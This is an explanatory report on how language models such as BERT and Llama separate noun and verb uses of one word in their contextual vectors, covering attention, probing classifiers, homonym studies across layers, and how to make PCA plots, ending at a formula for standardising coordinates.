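# How pre-trained language models represent parts of speech, and what two-dimensional projections of their word vectors can show

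## What is a contextual word vector?

A contextual word vector, or contextual vector for short, is the list of numbers that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word in a text. "Walk" in "a long walk" gets a different list from "walk" in "they walk home" because the model also uses the surrounding words. If the list has 768 numbers, it is also a point in a 768-dimensional space, so we can find which occurrences lie close together or project the points onto a two-dimensional plot. *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, by Coenen, Reif and colleagues, includes a well-known plot of this kind. In it, the occurrences of "walk" fall into a group of nouns and a group of verbs, although nobody had labelled nouns or verbs for the model.

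### From text to vectors

A language model assigns probabilities to words in a text, given other words in it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. "Walk" is common enough to be a single token. A rarer word breaks into several tokens, and a researcher then has to choose one token's vector, often the first or the last, to represent the whole word.

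Every token in the vocabulary has an input embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. BERT adds to it a second vector that depends on where in the text the token stands. The sum is layer 0. Apart from position, "walk" has the same layer-0 vector in every sentence ever written. (Some newer models, Llama among them, bring position in at a later step, and there the layer-0 vectors of one token are exactly equal.)

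The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one of the same length. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

Attention is the part of a layer that mixes in other words. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter ones, using matrices learned in training: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position *j*, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

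$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys, and dividing by its square root stops the dot products from growing so large that training stalls. Suppose the weights for "walk" in "they walk home" are 0.5 on "they", 0.4 on "walk" itself and 0.1 on "home". In "a long walk", the sum is different because it includes "a" and "long" instead of "they" and "home". The layer adds this sum to the vector already at the position, runs the result through a small network that handles each position separately, and passes the output to the next layer. Each layer usually runs several of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel. After one layer, the vector for "walk" contains information from its neighbours. Each later layer adds information from neighbours whose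 vectors already include their own context.

One occurrence of "walk" therefore has thirteen vectors in the small BERT, counting layer 0, so a claim about "the vector for walk" is incomplete without a layer number.

Transformers differ in which positions attention can reach. In a masked model such as BERT, attention reaches the words on both sides. In a left-to-right model such as GPT or Llama, it reaches only the token itself and the ones before it, because the program sets every later position's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. A left-to-right model's vector for "walk" in "they walk home" can draw on "they" but not on "home".

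### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Older methods used only a lookup table. The best known, word2vec, learned one vector for each word in its vocabulary, whereas a contextual vector represents one instance of a word in one sentence (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Coenen and colleagues describe the older kind of vector as a sort of "average" meaning. Noun and verb uses of "walk", for example, both affect the same vector during training, so it ends up as a compromise between them. A plot would have only one point for "walk", so it couldn't show whether the two uses separate.

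Schütze made this complaint before word2vec existed. In *Distributional Part-of-Speech Tagging* (1995), he objected that programs for learning grammatical categories from raw text sorted words rather than occurrences, which left no clear place for a word like "plant" that can be a noun or a verb. His method built a vector for each occurrence from four lists of neighbour counts. Two lists covered the words that tend to appear immediately to the left and right of the word itself. The other two covered the words that usually follow the preceding word and those that usually precede the next one. Grouping occurrences instead of words raised the average F score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.20.

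Schütze kept the word's own lists because context alone also fails. In "the soldiers rarely come home" and "the soldiers will come home", the third word has the same neighbours, so only the word itself shows that "rarely" is an adverb and "will" is an auxiliary verb. A transformer also combines the word with its context, starting from the token and adding context to it, but it learns how to combine them and can use words much further away than the adjacent ones.

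### What pre-training rewards

Pre-training sets the numbers in the embedding table and all the matrices, using plain text without annotation. BERT's procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random. It replaces 80 per cent of these with a mask marker and 10 per cent with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. It then adjusts the model to give the original tokens a higher probability. A left-to-right model instead learns to predict each token from those before it. In both cases, the penalty for a prediction is $-\log P(\text{correct token})$.

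Training uses no part-of-speech labels, but tracking parts of speech helps the model predict the next word. After "they", for example, a verb is much more likely than a noun. If the model shifts probability from nouns to verbs there, and this doubles the probability of the actual next word, its penalty for that word falls by log 2, or about 0.69. Gains of that size are available throughout a large body of text because, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, knowing a word's category makes its neighbours much easier to predict: English nouns are likely to follow determiners and adjectives, and verbs are likely to follow nouns.

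That explains why the model expects a verb after "they". The vector at "walk" itself also differs between the verb and the noun, because the model uses it to predict other words. A left-to-right model must use this vector to predict what follows, and "home" is much more likely after the verb than after the noun. A masked model draws on the vector through attention when it predicts hidden words elsewhere in the sentence, and the part of speech of "walk" helps narrow those down too.

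The effect predates transformers. Schütze cites a 1990 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict words and found that its internal representations reflected grammatical category. But the training penalty depends only on how good the predictions are. If the topic of the sentence or a stock phrase predicts the neighbours of "walk" as well as grammar does, using it reduces the penalty just as much. The training objective alone therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep a clear distinction between nouns and verbs.

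A frozen model is a pre-trained model whose weights researchers leave unchanged while they study its vectors. This matters because if they trained BERT further on sentences with nouns and verbs marked, a separation between the two would be expected.

### Part of speech, sense and homograph

Linguists define a part of speech by its grammatical behaviour, meaning how a word relates to its neighbours and which endings it can take. English nouns can follow "the" and take a plural, while verbs take endings for tense and person. The school definitions, in which a noun names a thing and a verb is a doing word, don't fit cases like "walk" in "a long walk", which is a noun that names an action. The number of categories depends on the scheme. Universal Dependencies, a standard for annotating many languages, has 17, while the Penn Treebank's tags for English also split verbs by tense and form.

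A sense is one of a word's meanings, as listed in a dictionary. In this report, a homograph is one spelling with more than one meaning or part of speech. Linguists often regard the noun and the verb "walk" as related by conversion, the process by which English turns a verb into a noun, or the reverse, without adding an ending. The "bark" of a dog and the "bark" of a tree are unrelated homonyms with the same spelling. Some writers use "polysemy" for any ambiguity of sense, while others use it only for connected senses.

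A word's part of speech does not always correspond to its sense. The noun in "a loud bark" is unrelated in meaning to the noun in "rough bark", but closely related to the verb in "dogs bark". Most of the time, though, part of speech and sense do correspond. *The Grammar of Sense*, a 1996 study, used a dictionary that groups the meanings of a spelling under numbered homographs, and asked how often part of speech alone would identify the right homograph. It always would for 98.5 per cent of word types, a figure that includes words with only one homograph. So when the uses of a word form two groups that match noun and verb, the groups will usually differ in meaning as well.

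### Why homographs make the right test

Most words have one usual part of speech, so a high tagging score is not by itself evidence that a model uses context. Jurafsky and Martin report that 85 to 86 per cent of the distinct words in two standard English corpora only ever carry one tag. The rest are common words ("back" has six parts of speech) and make up 55 to 67 per cent of running text, but even they tend to favour one tag. A program that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag gets about 92 per cent right, compared with about 97 per cent for the best taggers and for people.

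A vector that identifies the word therefore also contains most of the information needed to tag it. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.88 tagging accuracy from the layer-0 embeddings of Llama-3-8B alone. So if a plot of a thousand different words shows nouns on one side and verbs on the other, it may reflect little more than which words are usually nouns.

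A word's identity cannot explain what separates its noun uses from its verb uses when both have the same spelling. Every "walk" enters the model as the same token with the same embedding, so the separation has to come from the rest of the text, or from position. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore compare noun and verb uses of a single word. They treat "walk" and "walking" as separate items, because their different embeddings could reveal the category from the start. They also split the average vector of a word in a category into a part for the word, a part for the category, and a remainder specific to the pairing, such as "walk" as a verb. At layer 0 the remainder accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total.

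Even so, a word's vector can carry information about its part of speech before the model uses any context, in two ways. "Walk" with a capital letter may be a different token from "walk", and a capital often marks the start of a sentence, where an English verb is likely to be a command. BERT's layer 0 also includes position, so if the verb tends to come earlier in its sentences than the noun, the layer 0 vectors already reflect that difference.

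### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a label from the vectors of a language model whose weights stay fixed. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes $f_l(x)$ for the model's representation of a text $x$ at layer $l$, and $g$ for the probe, which maps that representation to a property $z$, here noun or verb. The researcher runs sentences with known labels through the model, stores the vectors from one layer, trains $g$ on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest.

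The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of a vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the word as a verb if $w \cdot h + b > 0$. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary meant to have nouns on one side and verbs on the other. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains a linear and a non-linear probe on every layer of a model, and comparing the two shows whether a flat boundary is enough.

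A probe must be tested on vectors it was not trained on. In a space of 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 769 points into any two groups, unless the points are specially arranged, so a probe could score perfectly on a few hundred training examples of "walk" even if their labels were random. A probe that covers many words can also memorise which label each word takes. Belinkov describes a control for this, due to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which each word gets a random label and a second probe is trained to predict those labels. The gap between the two accuracies is a better guide than the first accuracy alone, and it tends to be wider for linear probes than for non-linear ones.

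### Three meanings of "encodes"

The claim that a model "encodes part of speech" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

The weakest claim is that some probe can recover a word's part of speech from its vector, which is easy to show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that contextual vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, and even questions whether probing for such properties is well grounded. If a vector preserves the sentence in any form, a powerful enough probe can recover the sentence and work out the part of speech itself. This is one reason to prefer simple probes, and to ask how easily the part of speech can be recovered as well as whether it can be.

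A stronger claim is that the vectors are organised by category. For example, noun uses of "walk" might lie nearer to one another than to verb uses, or the step from noun to verb might have the same direction for "walk" as for "plant". Bondielli and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker claim, noting that a high probing score does not show how the information is arranged. Two-dimensional plots can at most provide evidence about that arrangement.

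The strongest claim is that the model uses the category, so that changing the part of the vector that encodes it would change the model's predictions. A probe can't establish this, because researchers train it separately and its score doesn't depend on the model's predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data chosen so that a given linguistic property made no difference to the answer. Probes still predicted the property from the models' vectors with accuracies of up to about 80 per cent.

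Language models are more likely to use a word's part of speech, since it helps to predict text. But *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that information must be extractable for a model to use it, but that extractable information isn't always used, and that the model may rely on a different encoding from the one a probe finds. For example, a left-to-right model could predict "home" after "they walk" by attending directly to "they" in a late layer, without using the noun-verb difference that a probe can easily read at "walk".

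## How does context separate the uses of one word?

The noun "walk" in "a long walk" and the verb "walk" in "they walk home" start with the same layer-0 vector, except for any difference due to position. A few layers later, their vectors are measurably different. Only attention moves information between positions, so any difference not due to the word's position must come from the surrounding words through attention.

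### What the first layers add

With position left out, the first layer computes the same query, key and value from both occurrences. Only the other words differ. Suppose the weights in "they walk home" are again 0.5 on "they", 0.4 on "walk" and 0.1 on "home", and those in "a long walk" are 0.2 on "a", 0.4 on "long" and 0.4 on "walk". When we subtract one weighted sum from the other, the value vector of "walk" cancels:

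$$a_{\text{verb}} - a_{\text{noun}} = 0.5\,v_{\text{they}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{home}} - 0.2\,v_{\text{a}} - 0.4\,v_{\text{long}}$$

So the first difference between the two uses consists entirely of their neighbours' value vectors. If the two weights on "walk" were unequal, the difference would also include a multiple of the value vector for "walk". A left-to-right model would have no term for "home".

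Attention gives each occurrence of a word a different sum of value vectors, but this alone doesn't group the occurrences into nouns and verbs. Even two noun uses, such as "a short walk" and "my daily walk", get different sums. For the noun uses to end up together, the value vectors of "a", "my" and "the" must share something that those of "they", "we" and "to" lack. Pre-training encourages this because "a", "my" and "the" tend to be followed by similar words.

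From the second layer on, the two vectors for "walk" already differ, so their queries differ too, and each layer can weight different neighbours depending on the use. Houghton and colleagues found that both the component that all verbs share and the component specific to "walk" as a verb make up a larger part of the vector in deeper layers.

The vector keeps information about the word itself because each layer adds its attention output to the vector that is already there. *Model Internal Sleuthing* compared probes trained on attention outputs alone with probes trained on the full vectors. In the middle layers, accuracy at identifying the dictionary word (such as "walk" for "walked") was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 with attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 with full vectors, so the full vector carries most of the information about which word it is.

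Some attention heads are largely responsible for bringing information from an informative neighbour into the vector of an ambiguous word. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for such heads in Pythia, a family of left-to-right models with published snapshots from throughout training. Their test sentences came in pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head in layer 3 put an average weight of 0.76 on the informative word when updating the ambiguous one. Attention from this head and a neighbouring one rose during training at about the time when the model's vectors began to match human judgements of how related two uses were. When Rivière and Trott disabled the heads they had identified, the match got worse, particularly in the smallest model. That model's heads were also sensitive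 to the informative word's position and part of speech, whereas a model with 410 million parameters had several heads that were robust to such changes. The experiment shows how context reaches an ambiguous word, but because "lamb" is a noun in both sentences, it doesn't test how context separates grammatical categories.

### What a left-to-right model cannot separate

Consider "Walk the dog" and "Walk times vary". The first "walk" is a verb and the second a noun, but the evidence for this comes after the word. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write the mask that hides later tokens as a matrix added to the attention scores. For three tokens it is:

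$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each row belongs to the position that the layer is updating, and each column to a position it might attend to. The first row allows only the first token, so that token's weight on itself is 1 and the attention output is $a_1 = v_1$. Both sentences start with the same token in the same position, so their first vectors are equal at layer 0. If these vectors are equal going into a layer, their values are equal, and the rest of the layer handles each position separately, so the vectors are equal coming out. By induction, they are equal at every layer. Many models put a beginning-of-text marker before the first word, but this doesn't change the result because the marker is the same in both sentences.

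If the noun and verb uses of a word have identical vectors, a probe must give them the same label, and any projection will plot them as a single point.

The problem also arises later in a sentence, wherever two texts are the same up to and including the ambiguous word. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb (the old are the ones who man the boats), but a left-to-right model gives it the same vector as the noun in "The old man sat down". More often, the preceding words differ but don't determine the part of speech, so the two vectors differ for reasons unrelated to it. Because of this limit, Rivière and Trott kept only the nouns from the dataset they used, 504 of the 672 sentence pairs. The ambiguous verbs were made clear only by the words after them, as in "broke the promise".

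At "Walk", the model has to predict the next token, and it does best to keep both "the" and "times" possible, so a vector that doesn't settle whether the word is a noun or a verb is not a fault. The vector at "dog" can include information from the whole phrase. The model therefore does contain the information about the verb, but at a later position than the one plotted.

In a masked model, attention at "Walk" includes the words that follow it, "the dog" or "times vary", in the first layer, so the vectors for "Walk" can differ from layer 1 onwards. Finding out whether they differ enough to form groups requires measuring them.

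A left-to-right model can also get round the limit if it is given the sentence twice and the vectors are taken from the second copy, where "Walk" can attend to "the dog" in the first. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) tested this on Mistral-7B, without further training, using sentences that began identically and then diverged. Without repetition, the vectors of the shared opening are "identical by construction". In the second copy, the average vector of the opening was typically closer between sentences whose endings meant the same than between sentences whose endings did not. Kukić and colleagues trained their models further on tasks such as finding names in text, and found that repetition worked better than removing the mask. Mistral-7B, with each sentence repeated four times, reached an average F score of 83.8, against 78.5 for RoBERTa,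 a close relative of BERT.

Neither paper tested repetition on noun and verb uses of one spelling. Repetition ought to help with "Walk the dog", but a plot would need every sentence in the sample repeated, because the second copy of a word has the first copy in its context, which could set it apart from words that appear only once.

### "Pack" in BERT

*Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2* (Mossing, 2021) measures how far apart the noun and verb uses of "pack" are at each layer of the standard small BERT. Mossing took sentences containing the word from a collection of film and television subtitles and sorted them by hand into verbs ("pack one's bags") and nouns ("a pack of wild dogs"). This is a small study, published as a blog post by one person, who described himself in the introduction to the series as a neuroscientist "just getting my feet wet" in the subject.

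His main measure was AUROC, which stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from signal detection, but Part 1 of the series (2021) derives a simpler reading. Pick one noun use, one verb use and then a third use of either kind. AUROC is the probability that the third lies closer to the one in its own category:

$$P\big(d(x_3, x_{\text{same}}) < d(x_3, x_{\text{other}})\big)$$

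Suppose a noun use lies at distances 3 and 5 from two other nouns, and at distances 4 and 6 from two verbs. The noun is closer in three of the four comparisons (3 against 4, 3 against 6, and 5 against 6), so the value for this occurrence is 0.75. The score is the average over all occurrences. It is 0.5 when distance is unrelated to category, and 1 when every occurrence is closer to every use in its own category than to any use in the other.

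Mossing also used a second measure that requires labels. He trained a linear classifier on half of the sentences, projected the other half onto the axis it learned, and computed the AUROC from their positions.

At layer 0 both measures were about 0.5, so the position information that BERT adds there did not separate the two uses of "pack" in these subtitles, even when an axis was trained on labels. Mossing then joined the layer-0 vectors of "pack" and the words immediately before and after it into one vector three times as long. With these longer vectors, plain distance gave an AUROC just above 0.6 and the trained axis gave 1.

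The jump to 1 means that three table look-ups already contained everything needed to tell the noun from the verb, before BERT had done any processing. A trained classifier can rely on the few differences that matter, whereas plain distance counts them all, including whether the next word is "it" or "your". After the first layer, the vector of "pack" alone did at least as well as the vector with neighbours attached, and the trained axis was close to perfect. Plain distance improved again at the second layer and then stayed roughly level.

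Mossing repeated the analysis on "stalk", "stem", "box" and "cuff", with similar results. Separating the uses by distance was close to chance at the input and somewhat better when neighbouring words were attached. With the word's own vector, the score rose over the first few layers and levelled off somewhat above the score with neighbours. The trained axis was nearly perfect everywhere except at the input. Because neighbours had raised the score only a little above chance, and the plateau was only somewhat higher, plain distance is an imperfect guide to category even in layers where the trained axis makes almost no errors.

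The adjacent words already showed whether "pack" was a noun or a verb. BERT's early layers made that difference a larger share of the distance between occurrences of the word, which matters because a picture drawn without labels depends on distance. The study covered only five hand-sorted words in one model from 2018, so it is weak evidence for a general claim.

### A hundred homonyms in 21 models

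Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. They chose 100 English words with two unrelated meanings from an existing set of norms, and 100 Chinese ones from a dictionary. In each language, half the words had two meanings that were the same part of speech, and the other half had meanings that were different parts of speech, such as "lean" (the verb for bending and the adjective for having little flesh). They used ten sentences for each meaning of each word. The 21 models came from four families: BERT and its relatives, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

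Their measure, the D-score, works with angles. They first turned the cosine similarity of two vectors into an angular similarity in degrees:

$$\text{AngSim} = 90 - \arccos(\text{CosSim}) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Two vectors that point the same way score 90, and two at right angles score 0. For each word and layer, they averaged this over pairs of sentences with the same meaning and over pairs with different meanings. From each average they subtracted a baseline, the similarity of randomly chosen words from the same sentences, because in many models even unrelated words have similar vectors. The D-score is the difference between the two adjusted averages:

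$$D = (S_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}) - (S_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}})$$

If uses with the same meaning are 30 degrees apart on average, uses with different meanings are 50 degrees apart, and the baselines are equal, then $D = 60 - 40 = 20$. The second angle alone would be misleading, because a model could place any two uses of a word 50 degrees apart, whatever they meant.

The table gives the highest D-scores of some of the models on English. The last column gives the layer with the statistically clearest gap between the two halves of the word list (different and same part of speech).

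| Model | Context it can use | Layers | Highest D-score | Layer of highest D-score | Layer of clearest part-of-speech gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both sides | 12 | 18.50 | 7 | 8 |
| BERT-large | both sides | 24 | 20.81 | 15 | 15 |
| RoBERTa-large | both sides | 24 | 13.04 | 21 | 5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | both sides | 24 | 25.32 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-2 | left only | 12 | 9.57 | 9 | 9 |
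| GPT-2 XL | left only | 48 | 15.83 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | left only | 28 | 16.86 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | left only | 32 | 16.87 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | left only | 28 | 13.99 | 8 | 8 |

DeBERTa-v3-large, a BERT relative with 434 million parameters, separated the meanings better than Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. Ma and colleagues credit access to the context on both sides of the word, and the models with the five highest English scores all have it. But RoBERTa-large also has this access and scored below all three Llama models, so it can't be the whole explanation. Size doesn't explain the ranking either, since the smallest Qwen model scored highest in its family. Scores on Chinese were lower throughout, with a maximum of 10.56.

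The models separated a homonym's meanings more easily when those meanings belonged to different parts of speech than when they shared one. This held at almost every layer where the two kinds of homonym differed reliably, and the effect was much stronger in English than in Chinese. One sentence in the paper's conclusion states the reverse, that models handle same-category homonyms better. This must be a slip, because the results section and its heatmap clearly show otherwise, and the next sentence calls the finding the opposite of what studies of people have shown. In those studies, homonyms that cross categories produced more brain activity, which researchers take as a sign of greater effort.

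In 12 of the 20 models tested on English, the gap between the halves was clearest at an earlier layer than the one with the highest D-score. It was clearest at the same layer in seven models and at a later one in BERT-base. Ma and colleagues suggest that models rely on part of speech in the lower layers and add other information in the higher ones. That fits Llama, where the two layers are 3 and 6, better than GPT-2 XL, where both are the last layer. The comparison also uses two sets of fifty words, which may differ in more than category. For example, a verb and a noun tend to have different immediate neighbours, and that alone could separate their vectors in the first layers.

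The test sentences probably inflate the models' scores. GPT-4o wrote the English ones, under instructions to use the bare form of the word without a capital letter. This removes clues from endings and capitals, as a test of context should, but it also keeps the target word away from the start of the sentence, which is the hardest position for a left-to-right model. The sentences are also repetitive. Of the ten that the paper prints for "lean" as a verb, seven have "to" or "would" immediately before it, while none of the ten for the adjective do. Text written by people would offer fewer such clues, and the scores on it might well be lower.

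### Which layers separate the uses best

Ma and colleagues found that separation in Llama and Qwen rose quickly and then fell in the later layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. It compares single pairs of sentences, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". In Qwen, the median cosine distance between the two uses was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones, and it rose again at the last layer. In Llama, the figures were 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48.

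Yet the next-word predictions that Scott and colleagues read from each layer kept diverging up to the last layer. Some divergence by the end was certain, because they had kept only pairs for which the model's final predictions differed. The late vectors therefore still distinguish the two uses, but the angle between the vectors understates the difference. A plot of only the last layer of such a model may show less separation than there is.

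A word's vectors always differ somewhat between contexts, so Scott and colleagues also measured words that only changed places, as "cat" does between "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for these words and 0.55 for the ambiguous words. This control rules out word order as the explanation for the larger distance, but part of speech could still explain it, since "cat" is a noun in both sentences.

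The studies disagree on exactly which layer best separates a word's uses, even for the same model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the D-score peaks at layer 6, which Scott and colleagues count among the early layers, but the distances they measured are largest between layers 7 and 16. Unlike a raw distance, a D-score subtracts the spread among uses with the same meaning. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, had already placed word meaning in the lower layers of Llama 2. For the larger GPT-2 models, however, Ma and colleagues found the last layer best.

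*Model Internal Sleuthing* compares how models represent a word's identity and its grammatical form. Its linear probes recovered the dictionary word with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of English models, but accuracy fell in deeper layers, most steeply in masked models. Accuracy for inflection, such as plural or past tense, stayed at about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout. This difference is weak evidence that models discard the word and keep the grammar, because the probes had to distinguish thousands of dictionary words but only a handful of inflections. The inflection probes could also rely on spelling, such as the ending of "walked", which would not help a probe identify the dictionary word "walk". The study did not separately examine forms that look alike but differ in function, which a model would need context to tell apart.

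Word identity fades in the later layers, but this makes little difference to a plot of one spelling, since every point is the same word. It matters more in a plot of many words, where points tend to group by word in the early layers and grammatical groups are more likely to appear in later ones.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers. Of the 56 probing studies that reported where their probes worked best, more named the middle layers than any other location. The studies typically describe the encoding there as "stronger, rather than exclusive", and Graichen and colleagues note that the line between middle and upper layers varies between studies. They also found that 85 per cent of 147 probing studies recovered syntactic information, though journals'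 preference for positive results may have inflated this figure.

Syntax in the review covers much more than part of speech. It includes agreement and sentence structure, which may need more layers to work out than whether "pack" follows "a" or "to". Also, 58 per cent of the results concern BERT or its variants, and 69 per cent of the articles study only English. For the small BERT, layers 7 and 8 are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for two groups of "walk". For Llama-3.1-8B, the D-scores point to layers 3 to 6, well below the middle. For an unmeasured model, the only safe course is to plot several layers.

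## How is a PCA picture of a word's uses made?

Principal component analysis, or PCA, reduces a few hundred vectors of one word to points on a plane whose two axes are the directions in which the vectors vary most. The calculation takes seconds, but choosing the sentences and extracting the right vectors takes much longer. A mistake in either step can produce two distinct groups that are unrelated to whether the word is a noun or a verb.

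### Choosing the word and its sentences

The first step is to pick a word with two common uses and sample only one exact form of it. If the sample mixed "walked" with "walk", some verbs might form a group only because of their spelling.

The form should also be the same token every time. In GPT-2, Llama 3 and many other models, a token includes the space before it, so "walk" after a space and "walk" after a hyphen are different entries in the vocabulary. A capitalised "Walk" may be another. Houghton and colleagues count capitalised uses towards the same word and leave the capitals in the text, because models learn from text that has them. That is reasonable in a study that averages over many words, but in a plot of one word, ten commands that begin with "Walk" could form a group of their own. It is safer to print the token number of every occurrence and keep only the occurrences with the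 most common number. The sample will then contain few commands, so the plot can't show where they would fall.

Finding enough sentences is difficult. Houghton and colleagues pooled six English treebanks (collections of sentences with the grammar of every word marked), totalling 706,323 words. Only 78 word forms occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and a typical one occurred 18 times as each. A plot showing a hundred noun uses and a hundred verb uses of a word will usually need a larger collection, and someone will have to label it.

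The balance between the two uses matters because PCA works with variance. Suppose a share $p$ of the occurrences are verbs, and the average noun vector and the average verb vector lie a distance $g$ apart. The difference between the categories then adds this much variance along the line joining the two averages:

$$p(1-p)\,g^2$$

If the two uses are equally common, that is $0.25g^2$. If only one occurrence in twenty is a verb, it is $0.0475g^2$, less than a fifth as much. The plot can therefore fail to show the difference between the two uses when verbs are rare, even though the model separates them just as well.

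The uses should be labelled before they are plotted, because someone who has already seen two groups will be tempted to give a doubtful case the label of the group it fell into. Labelling by hand, as Mossing did with "pack" in *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2*, is slow but works well for one word. An automatic tagger is faster, but it is most likely to make mistakes on ambiguous words. If the tagger runs on BERT, its mistakes may match BERT's grouping, which would make a plot of BERT's vectors look cleaner than it should.

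### Extracting the vectors

Next, the frozen model processes each complete sentence, and a program saves the vector at the word's position in every layer. The model has to be in evaluation mode because some models randomly set values to zero during training. If this stays on, the same sentence gives a different vector on every run.

Tokenizers split some words into several tokens. BERT's, for example, divides "overbearing" into "over" and "##bearing" (*Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, a blog post). For such words, Houghton and colleagues use the vector of the last piece. This makes sense in a left-to-right model, because only that vector can reflect the whole word. The easiest solution is to choose a word that doesn't split. None of the 78 forms split in Pythia's vocabulary.

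A program can also read a vector at several points within a layer. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) recorded vectors at six points in each layer of GPT-2 and Llama, including the output of attention, the output of the small network that follows it, and the running total after each addition. In the paper's plots, the attention outputs and the network outputs occupied separate regions through most of the middle layers, so a sample that mixed them would form two groups whatever the words were. The usual choice is the running total at the end of the layer.

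Each layer needs its own plot because vectors grow longer with depth. When Ning and colleagues put all layers in one plot, the long vectors of the later layers hid all other differences until the team rescaled every vector to the same length. The last layer needs extra care because many programs return its vectors only after a final normalisation step, which changes their scale.

### Rogue dimensions and anisotropy

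The vectors are now ready to project, but a few of their coordinates may be so large that they determine the whole picture. The first sign of this was that the vectors tend to point in similar directions. If they pointed equally in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine similarity of about 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found averages of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and nearly 1 in the last layer. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone.

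Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the effect to a handful of coordinates, which they named rogue dimensions. A cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and compared that average with the total. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13 per cent of the total.

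| Model | Layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

(XLNet is another early transformer, and GloVe, like word2vec, gives each word a single vector.) The cone therefore comes mostly from one to three coordinates in each vector. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180 while the others average close to 0.

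A coordinate that is large but nearly constant pushes every cosine similarity towards 1 but has no effect on a PCA plot, because PCA subtracts the mean first. If the coordinate varies a lot from one occurrence to the next, subtracting the mean doesn't remove that variation, and the coordinate can dominate an axis. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much the largest coordinates affect cosine similarities by removing them and recalculating. After they removed one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. After they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 23 per cent. The early layers had no coordinates this influential.

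The rogue dimensions mostly reflected features that matter little here, such as whether a token was a full stop or came first in its text. They may vary much less in a sample of "walk" that contains no first tokens than across all words. Before any correction, it is worth listing the coordinates with the highest variance in the sample, which takes one line of code.

The correction that Timkey and van Schijndel recommend is to standardise, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

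$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

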